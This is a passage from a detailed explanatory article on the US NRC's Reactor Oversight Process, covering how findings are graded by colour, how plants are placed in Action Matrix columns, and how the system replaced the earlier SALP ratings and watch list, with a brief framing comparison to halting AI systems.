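# The Reactor Oversight Process: How US Regulators Escalate Toward a Reactor Shutdown, and Whether AI Halts Should Work the Same Way

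## What the Reactor Oversight Process is and why it was created

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used the Reactor Oversight Process since April 2000 to judge how safely companies run the country's nuclear power plants and to decide what to do when a plant's performance declines. NRC staff grade each failing by colour, use the colours to place the plant in one of five columns of a table called the Action Matrix, and take the response listed for that column. The responses escalate from routine inspection to an order to shut the plant down.

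The NRC wrote most of these steps down before it knew which plants they would apply to. The process is therefore a pre-specified ladder, a set of increasingly strong responses with the evidence that triggers each one set in advance. In a discretionary halt, by contrast, officials decide to stop an activity based on the facts of the case, without a preset trigger. Anyone with the power to halt an AI system has to choose between these approaches or combine them. The NRC's history is relevant because the agency has used both. Until the late 1990s it relied largely on the judgement of its senior managers, and it changed course after they acted too late at a series of plants.

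### The NRC, its licensees and its inspectors

Congress created the NRC in 1974 as an independent agency. Up to five commissioners head it, whom the President appoints and the Senate approves. "The Commission" means that group, as distinct from the staff, who work under an Executive Director for Operations at headquarters and in regional offices. The company that holds the licence to operate a reactor is the licensee. It carries the primary responsibility for safety, and the NRC relies heavily on it to find and report its own problems, as GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1997) explained. (GAO, then called the General Accounting Office, audits federal agencies for Congress.)

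The NRC also stations at least two resident inspectors at every operating site, where they watch the control room, observe tests and maintenance, and respond to events. Specialists from the regional offices join them for particular inspections. Even so, GAO noted that the NRC sees only a small percentage of what happens at a reactor. Every plant, however good its record, receives at least the baseline inspection programme. King (2026), in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*, put this minimum at 2,012 hours a year for a typical two-reactor site, or about one full-time worker's year, before the cuts proposed in the same paper.

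### What the NRC looks at

The process divides a plant's performance into three "strategic performance areas" (reactor safety, radiation safety and safeguards) and those areas into seven cornerstones. The NRC's *Reactor Oversight Process Basis Document* (2022) gives the purpose of each.

Reactor safety has four cornerstones, which follow the course of an accident. Initiating events are upsets such as a turbine trip or a loss of off-site power, and the aim is to keep them rare. Mitigating systems are the equipment that responds to an upset, including emergency cooling and backup power. Barrier integrity concerns the fuel cladding, the reactor coolant system and the containment, which keep radioactive material away from the public. Emergency preparedness covers the licensee's emergency plan and drills. For the public to come to harm, an upset would have to occur, then one or more mitigating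 systems would have to fail, and then several barriers, leaving only the emergency plan to protect people.

Radiation safety has two cornerstones, one for the public and one for plant workers. Safeguards has one cornerstone, security, which covers sabotage and the theft of radioactive material. After the attacks of September 2001, the NRC moved security into a separate assessment to keep sensitive details from attackers. It put security back into the common table in 2012 because staff thought that two assessments gave an incomplete picture of a plant and could constrain the agency's response.

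Three important areas have no cornerstone of their own: human performance, employees' freedom to raise safety concerns, and the licensee's ability to find and fix its own problems. The NRC calls these cross-cutting areas. The designers relied heavily on the assumption that a weakness in any of them would eventually show up in the cornerstones as equipment trouble, events or inspection results.

Evidence about each cornerstone comes from inspection findings and performance indicators. An inspection finding is a failing by the licensee that the NRC has documented and graded for significance. A performance indicator is a number, such as the count of unplanned reactor trips, that the licensee reports each quarter and the NRC compares with fixed thresholds. The designers used indicators where they could find an objective measure, and inspections to cover the gaps and check the licensees' figures.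 Both are rated on the same four-colour scale, and a given colour is supposed to mean the same thing for either.

Green means very low safety significance, White low, Yellow moderate and Red high. The designers tied the colours to safety margin, the distance between a plant's condition and danger. At White the margin has shrunk slightly and at Yellow significantly, but in both cases the plant still meets the cornerstone's objectives. Red means an unacceptable loss of margin, though the designers judged that even a Red indicator would leave some margin before the public faced undue risk. For reactor safety, the boundaries between colours are mostly based on numerical estimates of added accident risk.

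### The five columns and the idea behind them

The NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026) is the manual chapter now in force, issued on 14 May 2026. Its Action Matrix has five main columns:

1. Licensee Response: the plant has nothing worse than Green against it, apart from any White findings that the licensee identified itself, and receives only the baseline inspection.
2. Regulatory Response: the plant has White results, and the NRC carries out a supplemental inspection to review the licensee's analysis of what went wrong.
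3. Degraded Performance: the plant has a Yellow result, and the NRC inspects more widely and asks whether the licensee's safety culture contributed.
4. Multiple/Repetitive Degraded Cornerstone: the plant has several Yellow results or a Red one, and the NRC carries out its broadest inspection, records the licensee's commitments in a formal letter and considers whether to issue orders.
5. Unacceptable Performance: the NRC lacks reasonable assurance that the licensee can or will protect the public, and the plant may not operate.

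Reactors have several layers of defence, so one badly degraded layer does not make the whole plant unsafe. The designers concluded that a Red result would sometimes reflect unacceptable overall performance and sometimes not. They made a column for each case, which is why there are more columns than colours.

The table sets a threshold below which the licensee fixes its own problems through its corrective action program and the NRC does only its normal inspection. Above the threshold, the NRC's involvement increases in steps that both sides know in advance. The designers wanted enough room between steps for the licensee and the NRC to diagnose a decline and reverse it before performance became unacceptable. They also wanted movement across the table's columns to replace fines as the licensee's incentive to improve for most violations. The NRC would keep civil penalties mainly for cases such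 as wilful violations, actual harm or interference with its oversight.

### The legal power behind the table

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires the NRC to ensure adequate protection of public health and safety, and the NRC's working test is whether it has reasonable assurance of that protection. This test is looser than it sounds, since GAO found that the NRC did not precisely define safety and instead presumed a plant safe if it ran within its approved design and the regulations. If the NRC is not satisfied, it can issue a legally binding order that modifies, suspends or revokes a licence, or that makes the licensee stop operating. The Action Matrix is internal policy and does not limit this power. The 2026 manual chapter expressly states that its contents do not restrict the NRC from taking any action necessary under the Act. In principle, then, even a plant in Column 1 could receive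 a shutdown order tomorrow.

### What came before: report cards and a watch list

For about two decades before 2000, the NRC graded plants through the Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance (SALP). The program grew out of a recommendation, made after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, that every licensee undergo a periodic, intensive and open review. Every 12 to 24 months, a board of three NRC managers reviewed a plant's inspection reports, enforcement record, indicators and self-assessments. The board rated the plant in seven broad areas, later reduced to four: operations, maintenance, engineering and plant support. According to NRC (1996), Category 1 meant "superior" performance and even Category 3 meant "acceptable".

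The watch list came from separate meetings that the NRC's senior managers began holding twice a year after a loss of cooling water supply at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1985. They discussed the plants that worried them and listed the worst. *Recommendations Regarding the Senior Management Meeting Process* (Travers, 1999) described the list's three categories: plants that were shut down and needed the Commission's permission to restart, plants running under close monitoring, and plants that had just come off the list. The NRC later said that listed plants usually faced a meeting with the Commission and a shutdown of one to two years, at a cost of perhaps $250 million to $500 million, and that investors took notice.

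GAO found in 1997 that the NRC had never precisely defined what put a plant on the list, despite the consequences of listing. Fourteen plants were on it at the time, and 41 had been on it at some point in 11 years. The NRC had identified about half of the listed plants as poor performers long before listing them. Managers discussed Salem in New Jersey and Millstone in Connecticut for three to four years before listing them, and they listed Salem only after its licensee had shut it down. They never listed Cooper in Nebraska, which its licensee shut down in 1994 over safety problems. Regional administrators could override the meeting's decisions, and regions treated similar plants differently.

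In 1993, for example, workers at Millstone made about 30 attempts over 74 days to stop a leak in a high-pressure steam line while the reactor kept running, and eventually made the leak worse. An inspector told GAO that the senior resident inspector had recommended a shutdown, but that regional managers overruled the recommendation because they saw no regulatory basis for one. The NRC's former Executive Director for Operations told GAO that he would have ordered the reactor shut down immediately if he had known. The NRC later fined the licensee $237,500.

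GAO picked Salem, Millstone and Cooper because the senators who commissioned the report were already worried about them, so these cases show how badly the old system could fail but not how often it did. Arthur Andersen, the consulting firm that the NRC hired to study the senior managers' meetings, provided better evidence of inconsistency. It found ten plants that were not on the list but had indicators similar to those of plants that were.

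The NRC argued that reactors have layers of protection and that the deficiencies at the three plants had not been serious enough to justify shutting them down. That argument is hard to reconcile with the NRC's later requirement that Salem's licensee deal with 43 deficiencies before restarting, since all but five had existed while the plant was running.

The NRC had chosen not to set criteria. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1987) had recommended guidelines on how serious a safety problem would have to be for the NRC to consider a shutdown. The same report observed that the NRC had ordered a few plants to shut down but not others with similar problems. The NRC rejected the recommendation because it believed it already had a deliberative process for such decisions and did not want to set out criteria that utilities and the public could consult.

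By the late 1990s, licensees faced very large costs from NRC decisions they could not predict, while GAO thought the NRC was too patient and too easily reassured by promises of improvement. David Lochbaum, a nuclear safety engineer at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, later wrote in *Nuclear Power Safety Report Cards* (2014) that SALP drew on so much material that it was easy to pick out a handful of examples to support a view already formed. The NRC's own leaders largely agreed with the critics. When Shirley Jackson, then the NRC's chairman, opened its *Briefing on Reactor Inspection, Enforcement, and Assessment* (1999), she listed an "unpredictable and lagging assessment process" among the criticisms and added that she and her fellow commissioners had voiced similar concerns. Published thresholds would tell licensees what to expect and make it harder for the NRC to put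 off acting.

### SECY-99-007 and the start of the new process

The staff's first attempt at a replacement, in March 1998, was a scoring system that would give inspectors' findings points according to their safety significance, add up the points in each area and compare the totals with thresholds. The Commission had doubts about the numerical scoring, about letting enforcement drive the assessment and about the use of colours, though the final process does use colours. Meanwhile the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, had drafted its own plan. It relied on objective indicators, with thresholds that separated a band where the utility responds, a band where the regulator responds and a band of unacceptable performance. These bands became the columns of the Action Matrix, so the basic structure came from the regulated industry, though the NRC staff reworked it after a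 four-day public workshop and added the inspection findings.

The result was SECY-99-007, a staff paper that went to the Commission on 8 January 1999. Travers (1999), in *Recommendations for Reactor Oversight Process Improvements (Follow-up to SECY-99-007)*, summarised its finding that the existing process was at times not focused on the most important safety issues, duplicated work, and was often subjective, and that NRC action was at times "neither scrutable nor predictable". SECY-99-007 proposed the seven cornerstones, a baseline inspection for every plant, and thresholds based on risk where feasible. It also called for guidelines on how to recognise and respond to unacceptable performance, which the NRC had declined to write in 1987.

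Public commenters on the paper asked what would happen to a plant with many problems that were each too small to cross a threshold but together pointed to something worse. Travers replied that the NRC's research office was studying whether it could analyse such problems in combination. In June 1999 the Commission told the staff to drop that work, but asked them to make sure the process could still deal with the breakdown of a whole programme, such as a licensee's system for correcting faults. Under the Action Matrix, Green findings alone do not move a plant out of Column 1, however many there are.

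The NRC ended the old system before the new one was ready. It suspended SALP in September 1998, and the following April the Commission decided to abolish the watch list (Vietti-Cook, 1999, *Staff Requirements*). The agency relied on interim reviews for the next year. NRC staff tested the new process in 1999 at thirteen reactors on nine sites, and on 2 April 2000 the agency extended it to every operating plant. Six weeks later the Commission instructed the staff to keep departures from the Action Matrix to a minimum, and to document and explain the basis for each one.

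## Grading inspection findings and performance indicators by colour

The Action Matrix is only as predictable as the grading behind it. NRC staff grade findings under the *Significance Determination Process* (2026), a manual chapter that took effect on 18 May 2026. Inspectors can grade most findings Green by answering a set of screening questions. A finding that might be White or worse goes to risk analysts, then to a panel of managers and often to a public meeting with the licensee. The NRC aims to settle the finding's colour within 255 days of identifying the problem.

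### From an observation to a performance deficiency

Inspectors start with an "issue of concern", a well-defined observation that may affect safety or security. Under the NRC's *Issue Screening Directions* (2026), it becomes a performance deficiency if the licensee failed to meet a requirement or standard, including one it had set for itself, and should have prevented the problem because it could reasonably have foreseen and corrected the cause.

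The deficiency is the licensee's mistake, not the broken equipment. If a safety pump fails because of a poor maintenance procedure, the procedure is the deficiency, and the NRC grades it by the danger that the failed pump created. If the pump fails for a reason that the licensee could not have foreseen, there is no deficiency and the failure gets no colour. The NRC may address such a failure through other programmes, for instance by imposing a new requirement on existing plants. The colours therefore measure the licensee's performance, and a plant can be in a hazardous condition that has no colour. Whatever the colour, the licensee must obey the operating limits in its licence, known as technical specifications.

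The NRC handles some violations on a separate track called traditional enforcement. It covers violations that are wilful, that obstruct the NRC's work (such as giving it false information), or that have actual consequences (such as a radiation dose above the legal limit). If the underlying deficiency might also rate above Green, a panel of managers decides whether to pursue one track or both.

Inspectors can also drop an issue without deciding whether it is a deficiency. They may do so when the requirement is ambiguous, resolving the question would take considerable effort, and the issue could not turn out worse than Green. They establish the last condition using the screening questions or a risk analyst's worst-case estimate. After an inspection ends, managers review its open issues every week to decide whether they are still worth the effort.

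### The "more than minor" screen and the 2026 change

A deficiency becomes a finding only if it is more than minor. Minor deficiencies get no colour, but the licensee still has to correct them.

Until May 2026, inspectors decided this with questions such as whether a deficiency could "reasonably be viewed as a precursor to a significant event". In the NRC's *Summary of the Staff’s Evaluation of the Proposed More-than-Minor (MTM) Screening Criteria*, the staff conceded that the manual did not define such phrases and that people with similar training and experience read them differently. Counts of findings also suggest that inspectors judged inconsistently. According to King, the NRC's regions recorded markedly different numbers of Green findings, and the gap peaked in 2013. It narrowed after the agency gave inspectors new guidance and training in 2015, so differences between the plants cannot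 easily explain it, although King noted that other factors also reduced the number of findings. The NRC gave the training only once, and its effect faded as inspectors left.

King proposed to replace the old questions with a test of actual impact, which differs by cornerstone:

- Initiating events: the deficiency caused an unplanned trip or another significant disturbance. A condition that might cause one later is minor.
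- Mitigating systems and barrier integrity: equipment was inoperable or unavailable. A loss of margin that leaves the equipment operable is minor.
- Radiation safety: there was an unplanned exposure or release, a breach of a limit, a realistic potential for overexposure, or a failed barrier in the protection programme.
- Emergency preparedness: the deficiency impaired the licensee's ability to carry out the parts of its emergency plan that matter most for risk.
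- Security: the deficiency impaired the licensee's ability to respond to an attack, or seriously compromised its control of access to the plant.

A law firm's summary, Morgan Lewis' *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), describes some of the finer distinctions in the final rules. A deficiency is minor if a mitigating system stayed operable and able to do its job without any repair, workaround or new analysis. If the system stayed operable only because of one of those, the finding is Green. The finding is also Green if flood or earthquake protection was degraded for more than 24 hours but less than 14 days.

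The staff had considered keeping the old screen or abolishing Green findings. Their main argument for the new test was that Green had come to cover too wide a range of findings. A calculation error that had no effect on a piece of equipment and an error that disabled it could both be graded Green, and the public had no way to tell them apart.

The staff also recognised that a licensee might quickly restore a piece of equipment without dealing with the cause, and that under a strict test of actual impact the NRC could lose its record of repeated failures or shrinking margins. Crowell, one of the five commissioners, voted for the new screen but took this danger seriously in *Commissioner Crowell’s Comments on SECY-26-0014*. He cited staff who dissented from King's plan to combine the higher threshold with an end to the regular team inspection of licensees' corrective action programs. They feared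 that problems would go unnoticed until they became more significant. The Commission approved the screen in a memorandum of 25 March 2026, but kept a smaller team inspection every three years.

The staff wanted inspectors to still be able to record an issue that fails the new test if it is novel, keeps recurring without effective correction, or involves a substantial loss of margin. Under the manual chapter, a review board discusses any such departure from the screening rules, and the director of the Division of Reactor Oversight at headquarters must approve it. Inspection reports can also list notable problems that fell below the threshold so that later inspectors can check on them.

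### How analysts estimate the added risk

For each deficiency, the inspector records the facts, leaving out hypothetical failures, and links the licensee's mistake to the condition it caused. The NRC's *Initial Characterization of Performance Deficiencies* (2026) then directs the inspector to the right grading procedure. Separate procedures cover reactors at power, reactors that are shut down, fire protection and several other subjects. If a deficiency affects more than one cornerstone, staff choose one using "reasonable judgment" and later check the choice against each cornerstone's share of the total risk.

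The procedure's screening questions classify the deficiency as minor, Green or in need of further evaluation. If it needs further evaluation, managers on an Inspection Finding Review Board normally agree on what the deficiency is and how to evaluate it, and a senior reactor analyst begins a detailed risk evaluation.

The analyst works with a probabilistic risk assessment, a model of the ways in which an accident could unfold. The model contains the upsets that could start an accident and an estimate of how often each occurs. For each upset, it multiplies that frequency by the chances that the safety systems and the operators then fail, and it adds up all the sequences that end in a damaged core. The total is the plant's core damage frequency. The analyst calculates it once for the plant in its normal state and once with the fault included, and scales the difference by the exposure time, which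 is how long the fault lasted:

increase in core damage frequency = (frequency with the fault − normal frequency) × (days of exposure ÷ 365)

The result determines the colour. The NRC also uses a second measure, large early release frequency, which is the estimated chance per year of a large release of radioactive material before people nearby could evacuate. Its thresholds are ten times lower than those for the first measure.

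| Colour | Increase in core damage frequency (per year) | Increase in large early release frequency (per year) |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Up to 1 in a million | Up to 1 in 10 million |
| White | Above 1 in a million, up to 1 in 100,000 | Above 1 in 10 million, up to 1 in a million |
| Yellow | Above 1 in 100,000, up to 1 in 10,000 | Above 1 in a million, up to 1 in 100,000 |
| Red | Above 1 in 10,000 | Above 1 in 100,000 |

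White and Yellow each cover a tenfold range of risk, so two White findings can differ in risk almost tenfold. Yet risk increases of 9 in a million and 11 in a million get different colours.

Suppose a fault in a backup cooling pump raises a plant's core damage frequency by 40 in a million per year for as long as it lasts. If it lasts 73 days, a fifth of a year, the increase is 8 in a million and the finding is White. If it lasts 146 days, the increase is 16 in a million and the finding is Yellow. The boundary falls at about 91 days.

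Often nobody knows how long a fault lasted. Suppose operators test this pump every 146 days, and it passes one test but fails the next. It could have broken at any time in between. If the analyst assumes it broke halfway through the interval, the exposure is 73 days and the finding is White. If evidence suggests that workers damaged the pump straight after the earlier test, the exposure is 146 days and the finding is Yellow. Repair time also counts towards exposure if the pump cannot do its job in the meantime, so 73 days of undetected failure plus a 20-day repair would make the finding barely Yellow.

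Besides assuming an exposure time, the analyst may have to judge whether operators could have restarted the pump in time, or whether the same mistake could have disabled a second pump. The NRC publishes a handbook of methods, but according to its *Significance and Enforcement Review Panel (SERP) Process* (2026), findings vary so much that analysts often need "skill of the craft". Analysts may depart from the handbook if they document why. A second analyst gets at least five working days to review the assumptions, the treatment of uncertainty and the consistency with similar past cases.

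### Grading without a risk model

For emergency preparedness, security and the two radiation cornerstones, the NRC has decided in advance how serious each kind of failure is, because core damage frequency is of little use for grading a badly guarded gate or a worker's radiation dose.

In emergency preparedness, the grade depends largely on which of the NRC's planning standards the licensee failed to meet, because the agency treats some as more significant for risk than others. The NRC (2026) revised this grading procedure in May, partly to clarify what each level of significance means.

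Under the radiation procedures, a finding's colour depends on factors such as actual doses, releases and failures of control. The NRC's *Change Notice 26-035* (2026), issued in August, changed the procedure for plant workers. Previously, a substantial potential for overexposure, or a compromised ability to measure workers' doses, could raise a finding above Green. Now each shows only that a deficiency is more than minor. The NRC also removed from the procedure the principle that licensees should keep doses as low as reasonably achievable. Four days later, *Change Notice 26-036* (2026) changed the significance of findings about radioactive discharges and transport in the public radiation cornerstone.

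The NRC said in April that moving the "more than minor" screen did not affect how it evaluated potential findings above Green. That was true of the April revision, but by August the agency had also changed the higher thresholds for plant workers. The same near miss could now get a lower colour than in July, though the danger to the worker is the same.

For security, NRC staff proposed tables that combine judgements of how likely an attacker would be to discover and exploit a weakness and how much the weakness would impair the plant's physical protection. The NRC does not publish its procedures for grading either cyber security or the mock attacks it uses to test a plant's guards, so outsiders cannot check those grades.

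Another procedure, Appendix M, uses qualitative criteria. Staff use it when no other procedure fits or when they cannot obtain adequate inputs for a calculation. They need a panel's approval first, unless another procedure directs them to it. This requirement makes it harder to use Appendix M simply to avoid an unwelcome calculated result.

All these grades go into the same table. A White for a defect in an emergency plan counts the same as a White for a broken pump, but no calculation shows that the two are equally dangerous.

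### The panel, the conference and the appeal

A Significance and Enforcement Review Panel must approve a finding before it becomes White, Yellow or Red. The panel's four voting members are managers from the office responsible for the inspection, the Division of Reactor Oversight, the relevant technical division and the Office of Enforcement. They must reach a consensus that all four can at least generally accept, and the Division of Reactor Oversight decides whether they have. If they have not, they exchange one-page statements of their positions and meet again, usually within two weeks. If they still disagree, more senior managers decide.

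The panel should meet within 30 days of the inspection report. If the panel decides the finding is Green, that colour is final. Otherwise, it assigns a preliminary colour. If the staff know so little that reasonable assumptions could move the result across several thresholds, the panel calls the finding "greater than Green" without choosing a colour, and the letter to the licensee lists the information the NRC needs.

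The licensee then has 10 days to say how it will respond and 40 days to complete its response. It can reply in writing or ask for a regulatory conference, at which NRC staff explain their assumptions and the licensee explains where it disagrees. The public may watch but not take part, though conferences on security are closed. Since May 2026, NRC managers can instead telephone the licensee before drafting a preliminary letter. If the licensee does not want to contest the result, the NRC skips the preliminary letter and issues the final one.

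When a licensee contests a finding, the staff review the new information, and the panel meets again if the staff propose a different result. If the NRC rejects the licensee's arguments, it has to explain why in the final letter. Letters for Yellow and Red findings also need agreement from headquarters.

If the licensee uses its full 40 days, about 215 of the 255 days remain for everything else, including the inspection, the risk analysis and the final review. The 255 days are a goal, and the NRC allows more time for findings that are complex or may be very significant. The most serious findings may therefore be among the slowest to get a colour, and the NRC changes its response under the Action Matrix only once the colour is final. It can send inspectors before then, because it uses a separate, quicker risk estimate to decide how to respond to an event.

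A finding's colour can change during review, as it did at Arkansas Nuclear One. In March 2013, a generator component weighing more than 500 tons fell during a lift there and killed a worker. NRC staff gave Unit 1 a preliminary Red a year later, met the licensee at a regulatory conference, and settled on Yellow in June 2014, almost 15 months after the accident. The change mattered because a single Red can put a plant in Column 4. The case shows that a finding can cross a major threshold long after the event because of information from the company that the NRC is grading. It does not prove that the first grade was wrong or that the NRC gave in to pressure, since the conference is meant to bring out facts that the staff did not have.

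A licensee that still disagrees can appeal if it meets the conditions in the appeal procedure, but it gives up that right if it declines to respond to the preliminary result. The number of appeals is therefore a poor guide to how often licensees think a colour is wrong. Licensees also have reason to argue only for a lower colour. Residents and advocacy groups who think a colour is too low cannot use the procedure, which is open only to licensees.

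The grading is only partly objective, because anyone can look up the colour once the analysts have a number, but the number depends on choices that competent people can make differently. King considered findings above Green more consistent than Green ones because they get more scrutiny. That is plausible, and it helps that analysts have to document their assumptions, but scrutiny alone does not establish that two panels would give the same finding the same colour. The best evidence would come from having separate panels grade the same cases. Even so, a licensee can now identify and dispute the assumption that made its finding Yellow, which was much harder with a SALP rating.

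### Performance indicators

Performance indicators leave less room for argument because each has a fixed formula. The best known counts unplanned reactor trips, or "scrams", over the previous four quarters and adjusts for how long the reactor ran:

trip rate = unplanned trips × 7,000 ÷ critical hours

Critical hours are those in which the reactor sustains a nuclear chain reaction, and 7,000 of them are about 80 per cent of a year. A reactor with 4 unplanned trips in 7,600 critical hours has a rate of 3.7 per 7,000 critical hours. For most of the indicator's history, White began above 3, Yellow above 6 and Red above 25, so this reactor would have been White. With one fewer trip, its rate would have been 2.8 and it would have stayed Green.

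Running time can also decide the colour. Three trips in 7,000 hours give a rate of exactly 3, which is still Green on those thresholds, but three trips in 6,500 hours give 3.2, which is White. A long refuelling outage could therefore change a reactor's colour without any more trips.

An indicator can return to Green because old trips drop out of the four-quarter window. If that happens before the NRC completes its follow-up inspection, staff issue a "parallel" finding of the indicator's previous colour, so the problem continues to count.

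In June 2025, NRC staff told the Commission that they planned to review the whole set of indicators. They hoped to design new ones that covered more of each cornerstone, and then cut inspections in the areas they covered well. They dropped the plan soon after starting. Industry representatives had told them that the NRC could target inspections using plant data it already had access to, without creating new indicators, and King concluded that a wholesale revision would not bring the expected benefits to either side.

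The staff later proposed cutting inspections anyway, citing the industry's improved performance. The NRC therefore reduced inspections without first getting the broader indicators meant to fill some of the gaps. Crowell called the decision to abandon the review a "missed opportunity". He had hoped for a more data-driven approach that would also suit new reactor designs.

Instead of the full review, the staff planned to examine indicators one at a time from January 2026. According to Benney (2025), *Summary of the Reactor Oversight Process Bi-Monthly Public Meeting*, the NRC and the industry wanted to start with the indicator that tracks the availability and reliability of important safety systems and the one that counts trips with complications. Participants were already discussing whether to abolish the second, since every such trip also counts in the main trip indicator and the NRC examines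 these events through inspections.

The Commission also approved King's proposal to end the separate inspection in which NRC staff checked the licensees' figures. Inspectors now make those checks as part of other work. King argued that the separate inspection had uncovered very few violations, and very few of those had changed an indicator's colour enough to move a plant to another column.

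## Placing a plant in an Action Matrix column

Once the colours are final, NRC staff place a plant in a column mostly by counting. They check which results above Green are open at the same time and look up the column. The count depends heavily on dates, so the same two faults can put a plant in Column 3 or Column 4 based on when inspectors met the licensee. The NRC has raised the thresholds twice, in December 2015 and May 2026, so a plant now needs worse results to reach the higher columns.

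### The entry rules since May 2026

The NRC now uses the criteria below. A result normally stays open until the licensee passes the follow-up inspection for it.

| Column | Open results |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing above Green, apart from White findings that the licensee identified itself |
| 2 | Any number of other Whites |
| 3 | One Yellow |
| 4 | Two or more Yellows, or one Red |
| 5 | No set combination: the NRC judges performance unacceptable |

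Whites never add up to anything higher, and they don't change the column of a plant that already has a Yellow. The exemption for problems the licensee found itself covers only White inspection findings. A White performance indicator puts a plant in Column 2 even though the licensee reported the figures, and a Yellow or Red finding normally counts whoever found it. Inspectors still review the licensee's analysis of an exempt White as part of routine inspection.

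The column now depends only on the colours. Until May, the NRC also considered whether several Whites belonged to the same cornerstone or the same strategic performance area.

The count of a plant's findings and indicators determines its placement in every column except Column 5. The NRC expects a plant to go through Column 4 and its inspection before Column 5, but does not require it. Managers cannot override the count for the other four columns. They can ask the Executive Director for Operations to approve a deviation, which changes the NRC's response but not the plant's column.

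Regional staff review each plant every quarter and can move it to another column between reviews if a finding becomes final. They announce the move in a public letter. If the cause is a security problem, the letter discloses only that the plant has at least one security result above Green, so outsiders can see the plant's column but cannot check the number of results behind it.

### When a result starts and stops counting

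Once the NRC has settled a finding's colour and told the licensee, it backdates the finding to the first day of a quarter, normally the quarter of the exit meeting, where inspectors present their results to the licensee. If inspectors present a problem on 20 June and the NRC grades it White in September, the finding counts from 1 April.

Because of backdating, slow grading does not hide an overlap between two problems, although it still delays the NRC's response.

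If inspectors present a problem as Green and later suspect that it is worse, they hold a second exit meeting, and its date becomes the start date. If they called the problem an apparent violation from the outset, the original date stands, even if they later cite a different requirement. A finding under appeal still counts, and it keeps its colour until the NRC notifies the licensee in writing of a change.

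A finding stops counting on the date of the exit meeting for a successful supplemental inspection, although the NRC must issue its report and a letter before the closure is official. If the licensee fails any part of the inspection, the finding stays open and the NRC schedules another visit. The plant also stays in its highest column until it passes the inspection for that column. For example, a plant that passes the inspection for a White and receives a Yellow in the same quarter stays in Column 3 until it passes the broader inspection for the Yellow.

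Until May 2023, every finding counted for at least four quarters, however quickly the licensee fixed the problem, so two Yellow findings eight months apart would always have overlapped. Now they overlap only if the first is still open in the quarter when the second starts. The change rewards quick repairs, but it also makes a plant's column depend on how soon the licensee is ready for inspection and how soon the NRC can send a team.

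Performance indicators follow a similar timetable. Licensees submit their figures about 21 days after a quarter ends, and a result above Green counts from the first day of that quarter. Even if an indicator is clearly going to cross a threshold, the plant does not change columns until the NRC has reviewed and posted the data. Regional staff can start planning the inspection in the meantime.

If the indicator returns to Green before the NRC inspects, the parallel finding replaces it from the first day of that quarter, so there is no gap. If the indicator is still White after the licensee has passed the inspection, it stops counting toward the plant's column, so the NRC's website can show a White indicator for a plant in Column 1. The plant moves to a higher column again if the indicator crosses the next threshold.

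### One plant over four quarters

The manual chapter includes a worked example in which a late Yellow puts a plant in Column 4 retroactively. The table follows that example but uses invented dates and adds a White trip indicator in the second half of the year. The plant begins the year in Column 3 because of a Yellow finding from the year before.

| Quarter | Events | Column |
|---|---|---|
| First | On 15 February the plant passes the inspection for the old Yellow, which closes. On 20 March inspectors present an apparent violation that may be above Green. | 3, which the NRC later changes to 4 |
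| Second | On 20 June the NRC grades the new finding Yellow. | 3 until 20 June, then 4 with effect from 1 January |
| Third | The trip indicator turns White. | 4 |
| Fourth | The trip indicator returns to Green before the NRC inspects, and a parallel White finding replaces it from 1 October. | 4 |

The new Yellow counts from 1 January because inspectors presented it in the first quarter. The old Yellow was still open on 1 January, so the plant had two Yellows at once, even though the licensee had fixed the first problem to the NRC's satisfaction before inspectors presented the second. If inspectors had held the exit meeting 13 days later, on 2 April, the new finding would have counted from 1 April and the plant would have been in Column 3.

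Any rule that counts by quarter will produce some results like this, and two Yellows within a few months are concerning on either side of the boundary. Still, whether a plant gets the NRC's broadest inspection should not depend on the date of a meeting. The NRC plans inspections about 24 months ahead, which makes it harder to time a meeting to influence a plant's column.

The manual's version of the example keeps the plant in Column 3 until the second Yellow becomes final. This is hard to reconcile with the closure rule, which returns a plant with nothing else open to Column 1 once the NRC has issued the report and letter. A real plant could therefore move from Column 3 to Column 1 in the spring, and the NRC could then determine in June that it had been in Column 4 since January.

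The White indicator changes nothing while the plant is in Column 4. If it is still open when the plant leaves, the plant goes to Column 2 instead of Column 1.

### Double counting and old design mistakes

A single mistake can produce both an inspection finding and an event that counts toward a performance indicator. To avoid counting the mistake twice, staff recalculate the indicator without that event. If the recalculated indicator is Green, staff count either the finding or the original indicator, whichever leads to the higher column. If it is still above Green, they count both.

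Suppose a reactor's four unplanned trips make its indicator White, but three would have left it Green. If one trip came from a mistake that also led to a White finding, the plant has only one White, because the indicator would be Green without that trip. With five trips, the plant would have two Whites, because the indicator would be White even without the mistake. Since May 2026, one White and two Whites have both meant Column 2, so the rule no longer affects the column in this case. It still matters for Yellows, since one means Column 3 and two mean Column 4.

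Staff do not apply the rule between indicators. If one failure pushes two indicators over a threshold, staff count both, so in principle a single failure could produce both Yellows needed for Column 4.

Old design issues get different treatment. These are past mistakes in engineering calculations, in the procedures based on them or in the installation of equipment. The NRC leaves such a finding out of the count if it meets four conditions:

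- The licensee found it through a voluntary effort, such as a project to reconstruct the plant's design records. A fault that came to light because something broke does not qualify.
- The licensee has corrected it, or will do so within a reasonable time, and will also prevent a recurrence.
- Recent routine work, such as normal testing and quality checks, was not likely to have revealed it.
- It does not reflect a weakness in the licensee's current programmes or procedures.

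The NRC still publishes the finding's colour and carries out a supplemental inspection. But a plant with an old design issue rated Yellow and a Yellow indicator goes into Column 3 instead of Column 4. Even an old design issue rated Red leads only to the inspection that the NRC would normally carry out for a Yellow. If staff are unsure whether a Red finding qualifies as an old design issue, they start with that inspection and extend it to the Column 4 level if the finding doesn't qualify.

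The exemption exists because a licensee might not search for decades-old errors if finding one could put its plant in Column 4. The column is also meant to reflect how well the company runs the plant now. As a result, two plants with equally dangerous faults can be in different columns. The conditions also require judgement, particularly the last one. A regional division director decides after conferring with headquarters. The NRC does not treat that decision as a deviation, so the Executive Director does not need to approve it.

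### The same Whites under three sets of rules

It once took fewer White findings to put a plant in Column 3. The NRC's April 2015 edition of the chapter defined a cornerstone as "degraded" if it had two Whites or one Yellow. One degraded cornerstone put a plant in Column 3, and two at the same time put it in Column 4. In December 2015 the Commission raised the number of Whites from two to three. The 2023 edition used that definition, and also put a plant in Column 3 if it had three Whites anywhere in the same strategic performance area.

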